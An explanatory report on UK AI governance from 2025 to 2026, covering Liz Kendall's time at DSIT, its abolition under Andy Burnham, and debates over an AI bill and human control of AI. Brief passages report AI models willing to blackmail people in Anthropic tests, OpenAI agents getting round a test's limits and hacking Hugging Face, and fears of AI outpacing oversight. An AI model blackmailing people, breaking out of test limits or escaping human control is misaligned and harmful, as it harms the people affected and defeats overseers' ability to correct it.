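Emily Darlington, a Labour MP on the committee, asked why a company would spend money on making its platform safe for children if there were officially none on it. She also said the ban would do nothing about time spent on gaming platforms, although scientists had told the committee that children's total time online mattered most because of lost sleep. Kendall said she was considering overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds and breaks in endless scrolling. She rejected Darlington's suggestion of lifting the ban for companies that improved.

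The evidence was still incomplete. Kendall had said in December that the best trials would take two or three years and that she might have to act sooner. Acting before the trials finish can be reasonable when children may be coming to harm, but it means nobody yet knows how well the ban will work. Parliament had not legislated for it when she spoke to MPs in July.

### The missing AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Kyle said that July he would soon consult on a bill, but he had not done so more than a year later. Within days of Kendall's appointment, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney urged her to produce a bill, in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). Olney wanted Parliament to establish AISI in law and give it powers over the most advanced systems. She quoted Kyle's warning that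 losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and cited tests by Anthropic in which most models proved willing to blackmail people.

In December, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Kendall about an AI bill. Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, rather than "a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah said that sounded like a no. In March, Baroness Jones asked whether the plan was to legislate case by case, and Kendall said yes.

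Kendall asked officials whether the Online Safety Act covered all chatbots, and they found that it didn't. It applied if a chatbot searched the live internet or let users share content with each other, but not if someone was only talking to the chatbot. She was especially worried about children forming harmful relationships with chatbots. The government used the Crime and Policing Bill to deal with illegal content from chatbots for users of all ages, and sought powers in a separate children's bill to act on the results of the March consultation. It was also taking a cybersecurity bill through Parliament. In March, Kendall paused the government's plans on AI and copyright, and in July she was still considering how to help smaller creators get paid.

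Ministers had a reasonable case for working this way. A narrow law can deal with a known harm quickly, while the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. Even without legal powers, AISI was already getting companies to change their models. Kendall also believed light regulation helped attract AI companies to Britain. Most of the leading developers were American, so Britain's power over them was limited. Lord Duncan, a Conservative peer, asked Kendall what she would do if they left in response to British rules. She said she would target specific harms and insist that companies obey the law.

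But the laws Kendall offered instead mostly dealt with harmful content, while Labour's manifesto had promised to regulate the companies building the most powerful AI models. She did deliver the manifesto's ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The government still relied on frontier AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. When Baroness Jones asked what the AI Security Institute (AISI) could do to stop a very dangerous model from spreading if it found one, Mian described the institute's cooperation with the companies but named no power to intervene.

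On 8 July Kendall told MPs that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years, which was far too long, and that technology would get round any set of specific rules Parliament made. She suggested that MPs discuss faster ways to update the law, and pointed out that they voted on a finance bill every year. Freeman asked her for laws based on broad principles instead of "whack-a-mole". Kendall said she was still open to ideas, but she had only 12 days left in the job.

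## Dismissal and her argument on AI from the backbenches, since July 2026

Andy Burnham, who had stood against Kendall for the Labour leadership in 2015, became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dismissed her the same day. He also dismissed the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor at DSIT, so their old rivalry may have had little to do with Kendall's dismissal.

Young (2026), in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*, quotes much of her parting statement. She thanked Starmer, promised Burnham her support and defended her work at DSIT. She said Britain needed "greater leverage and sovereign control" over AI, and cited two of her measures, the Sovereign AI fund and the AI Hardware Plan, as steps towards it. The plan had set aside £150 million to buy chips from British start-ups that summer. She expected the ban on social media for under-16s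 to be one of the government's lasting achievements.

Kendall also wished her successor well in "the most exciting and transformative brief in government". She never had one, because Burnham abolished the department.

### The end of DSIT

DSIT had existed for three years when Burnham divided its work among three departments, as Ball (2026) explains in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

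| New home | Work it took over |
|---|---|
| Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | AISI and a task force on AI to support the prime minister |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds | Science, AI adoption, and frontier and emerging technologies |
| Culture department, under Lisa Nandy | The Government Digital Service, the government's AI incubator, oversight of Ofcom and the under-16s ban |

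Burnham made Kanishka Narayan, Kendall's former junior minister for AI and online safety, the minister for AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, Narayan was the first AI minister to attend cabinet, but he was not a full cabinet minister. Khan (2026) recalls in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham had needed some persuading to give AI a minister at that level.

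Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said the government decided to abolish DSIT because technology and innovation were "not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all of it, so every department should deal with them. Some outsiders were not sorry to see DSIT go. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed its problems as low morale, constant restructuring, slow progress and too much deference to American technology companies. These complaints are fair, although breaking up the department adds to the restructuring he criticised.

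The immediate objection was disruption, and one consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. A more lasting problem was the culture department's lack of influence over other departments. The Government Digital Service did well in its early years because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to cooperate with it, a kind of power the culture department has never had. Ball also thought it was unclear how much of AI policy Narayan would run day to day. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected big plans for digital reform to recede, though she thought this might not be a bad thing after six breathless years.

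*House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers asked an urgent question within two days of the abolition, which put ministers under pressure to explain their funding and strategy for AI and science. Kendall's approach still had supporters in the party. The morning after her dismissal, *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy* (Coleman, 2026) urged Labour to secure Britain's place in decisions about AI before other countries made them.

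The worry about Narayan was partly justified. By September he held posts in the Cabinet Office and the business department, but online safety and the Government Digital Service were still outside both. AISI may have gained from the move. In November its directors wrote directly to the prime minister, who quoted their letter to MPs the next day, although they might well have done the same from inside DSIT.

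### Who controls AI

On 30 November, Kendall published *Prepare or decline* (2026), her fullest statement on AI since leaving office. She argues that AI should run through all of the government's ten-year plan and its next Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. She writes that AI has not been a top priority for government so far. That could include Starmer's government, in which she was the minister responsible for AI. She could hardly have said so as a minister, because collective responsibility obliges UK ministers to defend government policy in public even if they disagree with it.

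Her case for urgency rests on recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems building better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. Some experts expect it within a few years, she writes, so there is little time left to prepare. She wants the government to commit to the principle that humans will ultimately control AI. She has no objection to AI helping to improve AI, which she considers critical to its value, as long as humans are not "taken out of the loop altogether". In her view this requires:

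- more transparency about AI models, especially the most powerful
- independent checks of what companies claim about safety
- action to reduce the risk when safety is compromised
- openness about serious incidents.

A company could let AI do nearly all of its research and still meet the principle of having humans in the loop by keeping a few people to approve the results. Some of the work has already shifted to AI. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Kendall's four requirements matter more than the principle itself, because oversight depends on whether the people who remain understand what the systems are doing and can stop them.

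That afternoon Burnham said much the same to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees. The day before, he had received a letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages he read out. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were just as uncertain whether AI would come to build more capable AI without human involvement.

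Burnham told MPs that "humans have to remain in control of this technology" and put forward four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should do as much good as possible while being kept from people who would misuse it.

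The first three are very close to Kendall's list. She had posted her essay by late that morning, hours before the government published its account of Burnham's remarks, so she probably wasn't responding to him. Burnham may have been drawing on Liam Byrne, a Labour committee chair, who told him the principles echoed a report on AI safety that Byrne's committee had published a fortnight earlier.

In their letter to Burnham, De Zoete and Burnikell were more pessimistic than either politician. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always behaves as its developers intend, Faisal reports. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a problem for both Kendall's and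 Burnham's arguments, because independent checks can show that a company has failed to make its model safe but can't provide a method for making it safe. If the checks kept finding the same failure, governments would have to decide whether to stop the company from going further, and neither Kendall's requirements nor Burnham's principles establish who would have the power to do that.

### What a British law could do

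Kendall writes that British laws alone cannot deal with the most serious risks, because the most powerful models are in the US and China. She adds that if AI is going to kill us, "it can just as easily do it from abroad". She wants Britain to work with its allies and try to build consensus, using AISI's reputation to take a leading role in talks on standards and monitoring.

Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Kendall supports that but says the work can't wait for the leaders' summit that November, especially when the companies are asking for urgent action. Burnham accepted this in front of MPs. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the presidency, and AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami,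 according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Kendall is right on the narrow point about national law. Parliament can't send inspectors into a laboratory in California or stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. In July, several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. It is hard to think of a British law that would have prevented this.

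But people can want legislation now without believing it would be enough by itself. Sarah Olney and the 48 MPs who wrote to Kendall about Grok had already asked for it while she was in office. In September Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Khan was blunter, saying "Principles are not laws" after Burnham's appearance.

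Britain could turn most of Kendall's requirements into conditions for selling AI in the country. A developer would have to report serious incidents, disclose what it knew about its models' risks and let AISI test the models. Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent, but the government was already doing something similar to Kendall's proposal for cybersecurity. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that broke the rules.

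Byrne gave Burnham a reason to doubt that asking would work, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would really go along with the new principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried and had told him that governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but a company can want rules for everyone and still withhold information about itself until a law makes it disclose it.

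But a company that disliked the conditions could keep its best models out of Britain, and AISI might lose some of the goodwill that gets it early access. Ofcom's case against X also showed how slowly a British regulator can move against an American company, though X restricted Grok soon after the case began.

So a British law would be most useful for finding out what developers know and reducing harm in Britain, and much less useful for controlling recursive self-improvement in another country. Kendall makes a good case for an international agreement, but that isn't a reason to delay a British law until an agreement is reached. Her objection to a pause applies to the agreement too, because a company that gave up human control might move faster than one that kept it. She acknowledges that consensus would be difficult to reach for diplomatic, economic and security reasons.

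### Money, buyers and ministers

Kendall thinks Britain would have more say in these talks if it had more AI of its own. She calls for a radical increase in support, pointing out that venture capital investors put $194 billion into American AI in the previous year, more than six times the total for the EU and the UK together. The chancellor had just promised an extra £6 billion for shipbuilding, and Kendall asks what the same amount, 12 times the size of the Sovereign AI fund, could do for AI. She also suggests giving the fund a budget similar to the British Business Bank's.

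British start-ups often struggle to find money to grow without moving abroad or selling up, but the argument that funding them would give Britain influence over AI safety is weaker. A successful British chip designer would make the country richer, but it would give ministers influence over American or Chinese developers only if those developers came to depend on its chips. Not everything the fund supports is clearly independent of foreign technology companies, either. Kendall's examples include Isomorphic Labs, which was set up by Google's parent company, Alphabet. AISI seems a more direct source of influence, and the latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services.

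Her proposal on government contracts is cheaper. She says winning them is one of the biggest difficulties for British AI companies, and she wants a clear target for the state to buy more British technology. Every department would have to explain how it would shift its spending. A first large customer can matter more to a young company than a grant, because it gives other buyers some confidence. The risk is that a hospital or council buys a worse product to meet the target.

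She also wants a named AI minister in every department, with a strategy for AI's opportunities and risks tied to the Spending Review. Narayan can't lead the change alone, she argues, "especially when there is no longer a dedicated department" to help. Apart from that objection, her proposal fits quite well with the official reason for abolishing DSIT, since both would make AI the whole government's job. Her model is Brexit, when each department had its own Brexit minister. But for most of that period Britain also had a Department for Exiting the European Union, which suggests that ministers spread across government still need central coordination. Burnham's answer, announced the same day, is a cabinet committee on AI that he chairs.

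### Jobs

Kendall writes that AI's effect on jobs is arguably a more immediate and pressing concern than the existential risks. She thinks Britain is more exposed to AI because its economy relies heavily on services. She says AI is already creating work, in the government's AI Growth Zones and at companies such as Sage, Wayve and Graphcore, and is freeing employees from repetitive tasks. But she warns, as she did in January, that some jobs will decline and others will disappear. A few successful companies are not enough evidence to tell whether the gains will outweigh the losses.

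She takes some comfort from history, since every general-purpose technology from the industrial revolution onwards has created jobs as well as destroying them. This is in tension with her warning about recursive self-improvement, because earlier technologies took decades to spread, which gave many workers time to retire or their children time to learn something else. If AI starts to improve itself within a few years, people may have to change jobs much faster.

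Another former Labour minister, Darren Jones, raised the same concern that day in a lecture published as *A modern Britain* (2026). He said that AI would transform people's jobs and restructure the economy. He added that for almost 70 years Labour's economic thinking had relied on growing the economy, taxing the proceeds fairly and spending the revenue on public services.
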